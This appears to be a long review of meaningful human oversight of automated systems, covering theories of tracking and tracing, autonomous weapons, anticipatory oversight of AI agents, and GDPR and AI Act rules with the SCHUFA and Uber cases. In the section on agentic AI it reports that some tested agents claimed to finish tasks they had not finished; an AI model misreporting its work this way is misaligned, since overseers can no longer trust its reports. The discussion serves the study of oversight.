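Gaube and colleagues divide the preconditions for intervening into two groups. *Oversight capability* covers the person's authority, skill, willingness, understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues. *Intervention feasibility* covers whether a suitable action is available at that moment and would address the risk, given its cost, the effort it takes and the harm it might do. For example, a senior engineer may be capable of shutting down a faulty hospital system, but doing so may not be feasible while a patient's treatment depends on it.

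Perez draws a related distinction between the technical means to stop a system and the authority to stop it. For this study, two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept for analysis, about 80 per cent involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, someone usually had a practical way to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores but nobody had clear authority, whereas in cases involving vehicles, robots and AI agents the technical means were mostly missing. Cases in which people stop a system before it does harm are less likely to appear in a database of harms, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure how often oversight fails.

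Oversight may fail even when people have the authority to intervene and a working button. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. McCluskey died ten days later. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the intervention was feasible, but the people present either didn't understand what was needed or weren't willing to do it.

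Another objection is that power comes in degrees, so we can't simply ask whether an overseer has it. Some powers are too blunt. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Other powers are dangerous to use. An escalator that stops suddenly can injure its riders, and abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent.

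Designers can offer finer control. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a car that parks itself. The driver might pause it while small children pass, take the wheel, or make the car change direction earlier than usual to spare the ground around a tree. Herrmann wants each intervention to end automatically, so that nobody forgets to restore the normal setting. If people have to intervene constantly, he thinks they should replace or reconfigure the system.

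The power to intervene also depends on whether someone can still undo the action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that a rollback works only if there is a clearly defined safe state to return to. For actions with serious effects, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation beforehand and providing an undo function where possible. While waiting for approval, the agent could continue with work that doesn't depend on that action. The EDPS (2026) checklist calls for more robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.

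Sterz and colleagues agree that effectiveness comes in degrees. When they call an overseer effective, they mean effective *enough* for her context, and they leave open how much that is. A practical test is whether she could still prevent the harm by the time she learns of it. An official who can restore a wrongly stopped benefit within a week has enough power if the claimant can wait that long, but not if his landlord will evict him before then and she has no quicker way to help.

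### Power for blame and power for protection

An overseer may need less power to be morally responsible than to protect people, since we can blame Eva for approving the denial even though she could not have saved the man's benefit. Sterz and colleagues could accept this by giving up the claim that their first three conditions define moral responsibility in general. Their argument that an effective overseer needs causal power would be unaffected, because it rests on oversight's purpose of reducing risk.

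Giving people more power does not always make it easier to decide whom to blame. In a back-and-forth interaction, each answer the person gives changes the machine's next question, and each question affects how the person thinks about the case. Chiodo and colleagues argue that even a complete record might not show whose contribution caused an error. A driver who can only accept or reject a single route has less influence, but her part is much easier to identify.

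One proposal is that courts could learn from British cases about workers who inhaled asbestos in several jobs and later developed a fatal cancer. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts held employers liable if they had materially increased the risk. Judges could treat the people and companies behind a harmful automated decision in the same way, so that the overseer would not bear all the liability.

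*AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the legal scholar Melanie Fink shares the fear that overseers will become liability sponges and warns that heavier reliance on oversight may come with weaker safeguards elsewhere.

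## Control without intervention: systems that respond to human reasons

We could try to build a process that responds to the right reasons by itself, instead of relying on an overseer at the end. Suppose the benefits office had software that held back every draft a careful referee would refuse, for the reasons she would give. Her refusals would then never improve an outcome. If we want overseers to have power so that each decision fits the facts of the case, such software seems to achieve this without anyone intervening.

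### From a mind to a weapon system

The best-known theory of this kind came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human input. Critics say that these weapons cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that a machine should never decide who dies, however accurate it is. They also fear a *responsibility gap*, in which a weapon kills the wrong people and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The campaign group Article 36 therefore demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Many governments and scholars liked the phrase, but engineers could not work out from it what to build.

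Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that putting a person in the loop is not enough. She may be able to influence part of the process but not the part that matters morally. She may have too little information, for example if her whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. She may be unable to respond well under pressure, or may misunderstand what the machine can do. Blaming her for a war crime would then be unfair, and a court might well refuse to convict her.

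Their alternative starts from guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza had located in a single person's mind. Some philosophers think a mind can extend into the tools a person uses, such as a notebook relied on for remembering things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly treat the commander, the drone's sensors, its software and the rules of engagement as parts of one decision-making mechanism. We can then ask whether the whole mechanism would have acted differently if there had been good reason to. As with Jones, the answer depends on how the actual process works, not on whether anyone could have stepped in.

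### Wolves, huskies and snow

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate people from the system's effects. The precise meaning of "respond" draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and you leave the room to make coffee. When you come back, Federer is serving for the match, so you switch off the television, sure that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and you saw a recording of last year's final, which he won. He then wins this year's match too. Your belief is true and reasonable, but you would have held it even if he had lost this year, so it doesn't track the result.

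Nozick's test uses *subjunctive conditionals*, which describe what would happen if things were different. For a drone that checks a target for children, there are two:

1. If there were no children at the target, the drone would not report any.
2. If there were children at the target, the drone would report them.

The system must also track the reasons of the people who use it. If the figures at the target were armed men instead of children, the commander might have a reason to attack, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly.

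A system can give the right answers without tracking anything that matters. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classifies new ones correctly. But it looks only for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow and the huskies were not. Compare it with a program that looks at the animal:

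| Photograph | Program that looks for snow | Program that looks at the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | Wolf |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | Husky |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky |

If every test photograph shows either a wolf in snow or a husky on grass, both programs score 100 per cent. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the program that looks for snow scores 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A program tracks wolves only if it calls a wolf a wolf, would still do so against many different backgrounds, and would not call a husky a wolf against any of them.

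This is much more than the single reaction that Fischer and Ravizza ask of a responsible person. Applied to a weapon, their standard would protect almost nobody. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still accept probabilistic systems, and they let the required reliability depend on the purpose, so a care robot must respond better to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They also point out that we can improve tracking by changing the surroundings, so a car that cannot cope with cyclists may be under control on a road without them.

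### Someone who understands

The *tracing* condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame or praise them for those effects.

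At least one person must have both halves of this understanding. Imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimates the weapon. Nobody has both halves, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude there is a responsibility gap, even though everyone meant well.

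An operator can also be responsible for having accepted a bad arrangement. Airliners have systems that steer them away from each other in an emergency, and a pilot may sometimes need to override these systems. Before flying, she should check, or have someone check, that the aircraft will let her do what she ought to do. If she could have checked and didn't, we can trace a later collision back to that failure. But she has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and designers owe her a system that she can realistically check.

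Tracing also bears on a dispute about how close to an attack a human decision must be. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, wants a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close to the action in space or time. But they doubt that current procedures are adequate, because commanders would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, and whether an enemy could tamper with it.

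### Whose reasons the system should track

The reasons that count can come from people other than the operator. A self-driving car should obey the speed limit even if its passenger is in a hurry, because legislators' reasons also matter. People can therefore control a system without directing everything it does. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies this idea to drone swarms in emergencies, where people would control the mission's purpose and boundaries and any morally significant classifications, but not every movement.

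According to Veluwenkamp (2022), Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arrange the relevant reasons by their distance from the action. Suppose a driver turns right to leave the motorway because she wants to go home and get an early night before work. Her intention to leave the motorway is a *proximal* reason, which is simple and close in time to the turn, while her plan to be well rested is a more *distal* reason, which is broader and further away.

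They apply the distinction to a dual-mode car, which a person can either drive or hand over to an autopilot. Such a car may respond perfectly whenever the driver brakes, steers or switches modes, but not respond to her plan to get home safely. In 2016, a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The car responded to his decision to let it drive, but not to his goal of arriving safely. He had brakes and a steering wheel, so he didn't simply lack a means of intervening. A car that detected he wasn't watching the road and pulled over would have served his reasons better, despite being more automated.

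Responsiveness to distal reasons can require a car to take power away from its driver. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's suggestion of a simple rule that a system follows a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive, and her car lets her until she fails to slow down for an obstruction. It then takes over because crashing would conflict with her plan to get home safely.

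Kozlovski objects that reasons often don't settle what to do. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may find that neither is better and that they aren't exactly equal. The same can be true when a hospital has one organ and two patients who need it. If designers put every reason on a single numerical scale, the system will produce a definite ranking even when the reasons don't support one.

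This limits the case for relying on responsiveness. When the reasons permit either choice, a system could respond to all of them and still choose either patient. If we think a doctor or a public body should make such a choice, they must have the power to make it, either case by case or by setting a rule in advance.

### Good reasons and the user's own reasons

Veluwenkamp points out that "reasons" is ambiguous here. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, while a *motivating* reason is what moves someone to do it. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

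He argues that systems should track normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the tracking condition concern reasons of that kind. An addict responds to motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide one. She lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. A system that merely followed its user's wishes could be defective in the same way.

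But this interpretation creates a problem for people who want tracking to show who is responsible. They think that if a car responds to the driver's reasons, the driver is responsible for what it does. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, imply that all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, so that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. On these theories, if the suffering a crash would cause gives the driver a reason to avoid it, it gives the car's designer the same reason. So the car's response to that reason doesn't show which of them is responsible.

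Veluwenkamp sees three options for supporters of the theory. They could reject agent-neutral moral theories, which many people accept. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, the option he prefers.

His preferred option also helps with the case of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the weapon is under meaningful human control because it tracks the commander's bad reasons. If tracking requires good reasons, the weapon fails the condition, but the commander is still responsible because she understood what it would do. The drawback is that the theory would then rely on tracking to make systems behave acceptably and on tracing to make people responsible for them,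 so it would no longer have a single kind of control that does both.

Kozlovski worries that a system that tracked only normative reasons would interfere too much. Suppose a gambling addict tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. His reasons are terrible, but it is not obvious the car should refuse. Designers could program the car not to assess a passenger's choice of destination. Veluwenkamp could also reply that respect for a person's choices is itself a normative reason.

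### Setting norms before an agent acts

AI agents make the question more pressing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research leader whose agent sorts her messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. At 40 items an hour for eight hours, spending a minute checking each would take her more than five hours a day. If she only looked for patterns afterwards, she might find them too late.

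A series of individually defensible decisions could also form a pattern that is hard to defend. Students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, when the diary is already full. The agent has a good reason to decline each request, but after a week most of the people it has turned away are students. No single refusal clearly violates the leader's commitment to teaching them, which is a distal reason.

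Baum and colleagues propose that she set out a *normative agenda* before the agent starts work. In it she states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, and which considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case. She also lists escalation conditions, such as high stakes or an unfamiliar situation, under which the agent must ask her or hand back control. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. She might discover only then that she had never told the agent how much students matter to her.

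The proposal also depends on the software, which must let her express reasons with exceptions, for instance that the agent may decline a journalist's request unless the journalist is an old collaborator. A person with limited time must be able to read the records, and her revisions must reach the agent promptly. Baum and colleagues think that if high-risk agents can't meet these requirements, people should postpone using them. They cite a test of working agents that found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and an inspection that relied on such reports would be worthless.

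Baum and colleagues also think the leader must answer for harms within her role even if she did nothing wrong. Suppose her agent reveals a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. She owes the draft's author an explanation, which may be a justification, an excuse or an apology, but she does not necessarily deserve blame. They call this "strict moral answerability", by analogy with legal offences that require no fault.

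The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that she can't be answerable if she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against the harm. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. This is plausible if answering means giving an explanation, but it would be much harder to accept if answering meant being punished. When the agent fails to follow a good agenda, the company that provided the agent must answer too, but this doesn't make her less answerable.

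The leader's role also provides a reply to Veluwenkamp. Even if everyone has some reason to care about students, she has a particular duty to the ones she supervises, so the agenda contains *her* reasons. This reply works where somebody has such a role, but we then identify who must answer more from the role than from the agent's response to those reasons.

### Power used earlier

With anticipatory oversight, a person still has the power to change outcomes but exercises much of it earlier. If the leader had told the agent to put students first, it would have declined different meetings. She therefore had the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require, though she used it before the requests arrived. Baum and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to intervention, and the escalation conditions also give her a chance to intervene later.

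Early power lets her affect a thousand decisions with one sentence in the agenda, but she has to use it before she knows the details of any of them. Someone who reviews a single request may learn that the student is about to drop out, which the agenda might not mention.

We can imagine a version of Frankfurt's example in which she has no such power. She writes a good agenda for good reasons, but if she had written anything else, her head of department would secretly have replaced it with the agenda she actually wrote. The agent still treats students well, and she still deserves some credit. Responsiveness is enough here because the agenda happens to be right. If she later finds that it harms someone, she can't correct it. Baum and colleagues require that revisions reach the agent, so their proposal would rule this arrangement out.

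An organisation could also write agendas and keep records without letting either affect what its agents do. Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal could produce this illusion of control. They think their requirements would make the illusion easier to detect, but they don't think the requirements would prevent it.

### Whom people blame

*Tracking* and *tracing* are philosophers' terms, and other people may assign blame differently. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two online experiments with 780 participants in total. Participants read about a hospital whose AI triage system, Astra, wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. They then rated the moral responsibility of the nurse who operated Astra, the IT staff who designed it, the hospital board that commissioned it, and Astra itself.

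In the first experiment, 260 people read that the nurse had to authorise Astra's decisions, that she could intervene when necessary, or that no human was involved once the system was running. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar in the first two versions but differed significantly from those in the third. The differences were more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse, which is very large, and more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. Ratings of Astra hardly changed.

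The second experiment, with 520 people, repeated the three versions and also varied whether the hospital's arrangements satisfied tracking and tracing. When they didn't, blame shifted towards the IT staff and the board. The effect was statistically significant but modest, explaining about 2 per cent of the remaining variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. The arrangements made no significant difference to ratings of the nurse or Astra, explaining less than 0.1 per cent of the remaining variation.

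So participants didn't excuse the nurse when the system's design was at fault. Similarly, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human had the option of taking control. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes a study of partly automated cars in which participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes, even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to avoid them.

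People's ratings don't show who deserves blame. If the nurse could not have known that Astra was unreliable, the participants may have been unfair to her. But the results suggest that a hospital may not be able to protect its nurses from blame through better design, because the public may go on blaming whoever was closest to the machine.

### A weapon nobody can recall

The hardest test for this view is a system that tracks human reasons well until its surroundings change, and that nobody can then stop. Wood (2026) defends using some weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. He thinks people can control them by setting limits beforehand. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell a tank from a car. It can't tell a tank from a bulldozer, so a commander should keep it away from building sites. Over farmland, she might use it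 only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. She could also set it to switch itself off after an hour.

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. If he sets his office thermostat in the morning, he controls the temperature, even though the thermostat can't respond to the fact that a visiting colleague's illness makes cold rooms dangerous. If he forgets about the colleague, he has control and uses it badly. A defender of tracking could answer that Wood is part of the system, which failed to respond to a moral reason because he forgot about the colleague.

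Suppose a commander sends Wood's anti-tank weapon over farmland for twelve hours at night. She understands its limits and has good evidence that no farmers will be out. At midnight a river bursts its banks, and farmers drive their heaviest machines into the fields to build a barrier. An officer sees them on a live video feed but cannot recall the weapon.

Until midnight, the weapon would have attacked only tanks in any situation the commander had reason to expect. But this depended on the absence of farm machinery, much as the wolf program depended on snow. A defender of tracking could say that the weapon never met the condition, because a wide enough range of situations includes floods. This saves the theory but makes it harder to use, since a commander would have to imagine every relevant change in advance. If she can't, the arrangement needs some way to respond to surprises, and an obvious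 one is to let a person who notices them stop the weapon.

Tracing works better as an account of responsibility. The commander knew what the weapon could do and accepted responsibility for using it. By Baum and colleagues' standard, she would owe the farmers' families an explanation even if nobody could have predicted the flood. But her answerability doesn't protect the farmers, and neither does the alertness of the officer, who sees the reason to stop the weapon and would stop it if she could.

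A shorter mission would have made the disaster less likely. If the chance of such a change were 1 per cent in each hour, independent of the other hours, it would rise to about 11 per cent over a twelve-hour mission. Setting the weapon to switch itself off is another way to use power in advance, and it works even if no one foresees what might go wrong.

A recall button is not always worth having. Some missile defences must act faster than a person can, so a button would add little once an attack had begun, and the people who deploy them have to rely on the limits they set beforehand. But the officer watching the farmers had time to act, and a recall button could have saved lives.

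## What the law counts as human involvement

If a law required only that a human be involved in a decision, an organisation could comply by paying someone to click "approve". Lawmakers, courts and regulators have therefore tried to define what a person must do, or be able to do, for their involvement to count. Most of their definitions include authority to change the decision, real consideration of the case, or both. The first is the legal counterpart of the power to intervene, and the second resembles responsiveness to reasons.

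Neither match is exact. Eva has the authority to refuse a draft, but her manager approves whatever she refuses, so she has no power over the outcome. A lawyer will usually ask whether a reviewer looked at the file, whereas Fischer and Ravizza would ask what the reviewer would have done if the file had been different.

### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation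 relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human to the process, because Article 22 and its safeguards no longer apply if a person takes part in the decision. Under a literal reading, a single click might count as taking part.

The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 rule out that reading. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the guidelines' warning that organisations cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, a review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

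The guidelines require both the power to change the outcome and consideration of the data. Fay's buttons are disconnected, so her office's rulings would be solely automated even if she read every file carefully. Dot could overturn any draft, but she misses every fault and signs everything, so her office would have trouble showing that she considers the data.

Bea, who sees what is wrong with a draft and signs it anyway, is harder to classify. She has considered the data and has the authority to refuse, so she appears to satisfy the guidelines, although her review protects nobody. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the guidelines require a reviewer to be receptive to reasons, but it is unclear whether they also require the reviewer to react to them. A regulator could argue that a review is not meaningful if it never affects the decision, but would then have to prove that Bea's review never affects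 it.

### A score that settles the matter

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to businesses. A lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

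That defence failed in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The Court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person significantly. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To establish a significant effect, it relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

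The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ under the rules on automated decisions. The bank couldn't explain it either, because lenders generally don't have that information.

Under the judgment, a company in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applies and the company provides the safeguards that go with it.

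A credit score can be the decision even if a loan officer has the authority to approve the loan. The Court looked at how closely the banks' decisions followed the scores and did not examine what any loan officer had read or thought. Chiodo and colleagues reached a similar view about a bank that simply followed credit scores.

This is useful evidence, but it can mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its staff may look only at the score, or they may read every file and find a good reason to lend in only ten cases. To know which, we would need to know what they would have decided if the same applicants had better scores. If they would still have refused most of the 990, they were responding mainly to the applicants' circumstances rather than the score.

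The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. Its argument about circumvention also concerned an arrangement between a scoring company, a lender and an applicant. That part of the argument is weaker when one office both calculates the score and makes the decision, because the applicant at least knows whom to ask about both.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged the work of human reviewers more directly. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the judgments, nobody at Uber heard the drivers' side. Uber claimed that its software only flagged possible fraud and that its Risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand.

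A lower court had found meaningful human intervention on the basis of Uber's explanation. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber said that a specialised team followed internal protocols and drew on its own experience, and that two of its employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone.

In April 2023, the appeal court overturned that finding. It found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, and therefore held that the decisions were solely automated. Uber had offered no adequate evidence to the contrary. WageIndicator notes that the court had no examples or figures for cases where the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its final decision on the conversation.

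If Uber's description was right, each of the two employees could veto a deactivation, so they had ample authority. Uber lost because it could not show that they had used that authority with any thought. Requiring the company to produce the evidence matters because a driver in London or Lisbon cannot find out what an employee in Kraków read before deciding.

The court's interest in conversations is understandable, because a driver accused of fraud may have an innocent explanation that the records don't contain and that a reviewer won't hear without asking. But a reviewer could study the driver's trip records carefully without ever calling him.

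The linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was less about reviewers. According to WageIndicator, the drivers asked about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how Ola allocated journeys. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reported that the court found largely for the drivers. Like a SCHUFA score, Ola's fraud score can affect what happens to a person before any reviewer sees their case.

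Whether a driver receives an explanation can depend on a finding that the human review was symbolic. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but Metikoš (2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether this right covers all automated decisions or only those under Article 22. If it covers only Article 22 decisions, a company that can show there was a proper human review may not have to explain its algorithm.

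The Dutch regulator has since fined Uber nearly €825 million, partly for automatically deactivating drivers suspected of fraud, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from the CNIL, the French authority that helped with the investigation. The regulator also said that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, according to a news report on Euronext. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and considers the fine disproportionate. It says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

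### How a regulator could test each element

The Dutch Data Protection Authority wrote its draft for people who design or carry out human reviews. It offers questions to guide them but warns that not every question will suit every process.

Several of the questions concern consideration, such as whether reviewers can take account of circumstances that the algorithm ignores, and whether they have, or can get, more information than it has. In the draft's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late. A reviewer might quickly see that he had been at the dentist, but she could not discover this from the clocking-in times alone. An office that withholds information can therefore prevent even a conscientious reviewer from giving a case real consideration. The regulator warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no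 room to decide what is relevant.

More information is not always better. The draft points out that reviewers have their own biases, and that requests for further details can burden the person concerned.

Other questions concern reviewers' authority, including how they can go against the algorithm and whether they can correct its data. A formal right to disagree may make little difference in practice. In one of the draft's examples, an intermediary who handles insurance claims tells reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. In another, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant's covering letter a 9 for leadership. The interviewer may start to doubt herself because her impression is harder to explain than a number.

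The 2025 EDPS paper adds that people may be afraid to override a recommendation in case it later proves correct. It also describes a case in which the reviewers had no authority at all. In 2020, Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

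Police officers in Durham had the opposite problem. They kept the final decision on whether a suspect went into custody or a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the risk category that a program called HART had assigned. In such cases, the EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation", meaning that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should supervise the system as though it were operating by itself. The EDPS presents this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law, but it fits well with the SCHUFA judgment.

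An inspector who visited the benefits offices described earlier could test the two elements separately. She could test authority by taking the last fifty drafts that reviewers refused and finding out what happened to each claimant. In Eva's office, she would find that the manager had approved every refused draft. She could test consideration by slipping some drafts with known faults into the queue, making sure that none took effect, and seeing which ones the reviewers refused. Bea and Dot would both sign them all, so the inspector would then have to ask them what they had noticed. If Bea could describe the missing letter, the office would need to find out why she signs, because more training in how to read a file would be of little use.

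### Override, stop and authority in the AI Act

The GDPR's rule depends on whether a person took a real part in a decision. The AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems even if they only make recommendations. The Act divides oversight duties between the *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

The provider's duties are set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current official text. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled", as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

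- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

The deployer's main duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, which should help an inspector reconstruct what happened.

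Together, these rules require overseers to have both the technical means to intervene and the authority to use them, much like the causal power that Sterz and colleagues include in their four conditions for effective oversight. Eva's case would still be difficult, because a court would have to decide whether someone whose manager reverses all her refusals has the "necessary" authority.

The Act is less demanding about consideration. Providers must make it *possible* for an overseer to understand and question an output, and deployers must choose someone competent, but neither article generally requires the overseer to examine each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement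 for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Uber's experience also suggests that a second signature proves little unless someone can show what the signatories checked.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that Article 14 presumes overseers have "almost superhuman capacities", since one person may have to monitor a complex system, detect its faults, interpret its output and know when to stop it. They suggest that EU lawmakers develop common definitions for the human roles in different laws. The Digital Services Act, for instance, brings in qualified staff only after a user complains about a platform's decision to remove content, when the harm may already have been done.

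None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them a few weeks before that date through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits;
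- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

The postponement left the wording of both articles unchanged. A system already in use by the relevant date will generally be exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefits office that installs drafting software in 2027 might use it for about three years before the Act requires anyone to oversee it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime. The Commission can limit the oversight duties for some products if other EU safety laws provide equivalent protection.

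### Who must prevent automation bias

Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the article takes the wrong approach to this bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to be *aware* of the bias but leaves open who must prevent it.

A warning on the screen might be enough to make a reviewer aware that she could rely too much on the software, but it would help her little if she had two hundred files to finish by five o'clock. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer sets the workload and decides whether to reward speed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects causes of automation bias in the setting where people use the system. Article 26 does require deployers to provide training and support,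 but it doesn't mention automation bias.

Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a reviewer who approves a wrong draft may have trusted the software too much or may have weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. Someone who can define automation bias may still be subject to it. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be responsible for the result.

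The European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act moved slightly in the other direction. The Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now need only take measures to support that literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter training duty for overseers of high-risk systems remains. The Commission must still issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to specify what deployers must do about workload.

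### The United Kingdom and California

Section 80 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This writes into statute a test that EU regulators had reached by interpreting the word "solely".

The section doesn't define "meaningful". Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. This requirement resembles the SCHUFA judgment in treating heavy reliance on a score as a reason to doubt the human's contribution. The section doesn't mention the reviewer's authority or what she must read. Ministers may make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement are meaningful, so they could settle the question for a whole class of cases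 without looking at any individual reviewer.

The section also makes the classification less important, because British organisations may now make most significant decisions by purely automated means, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

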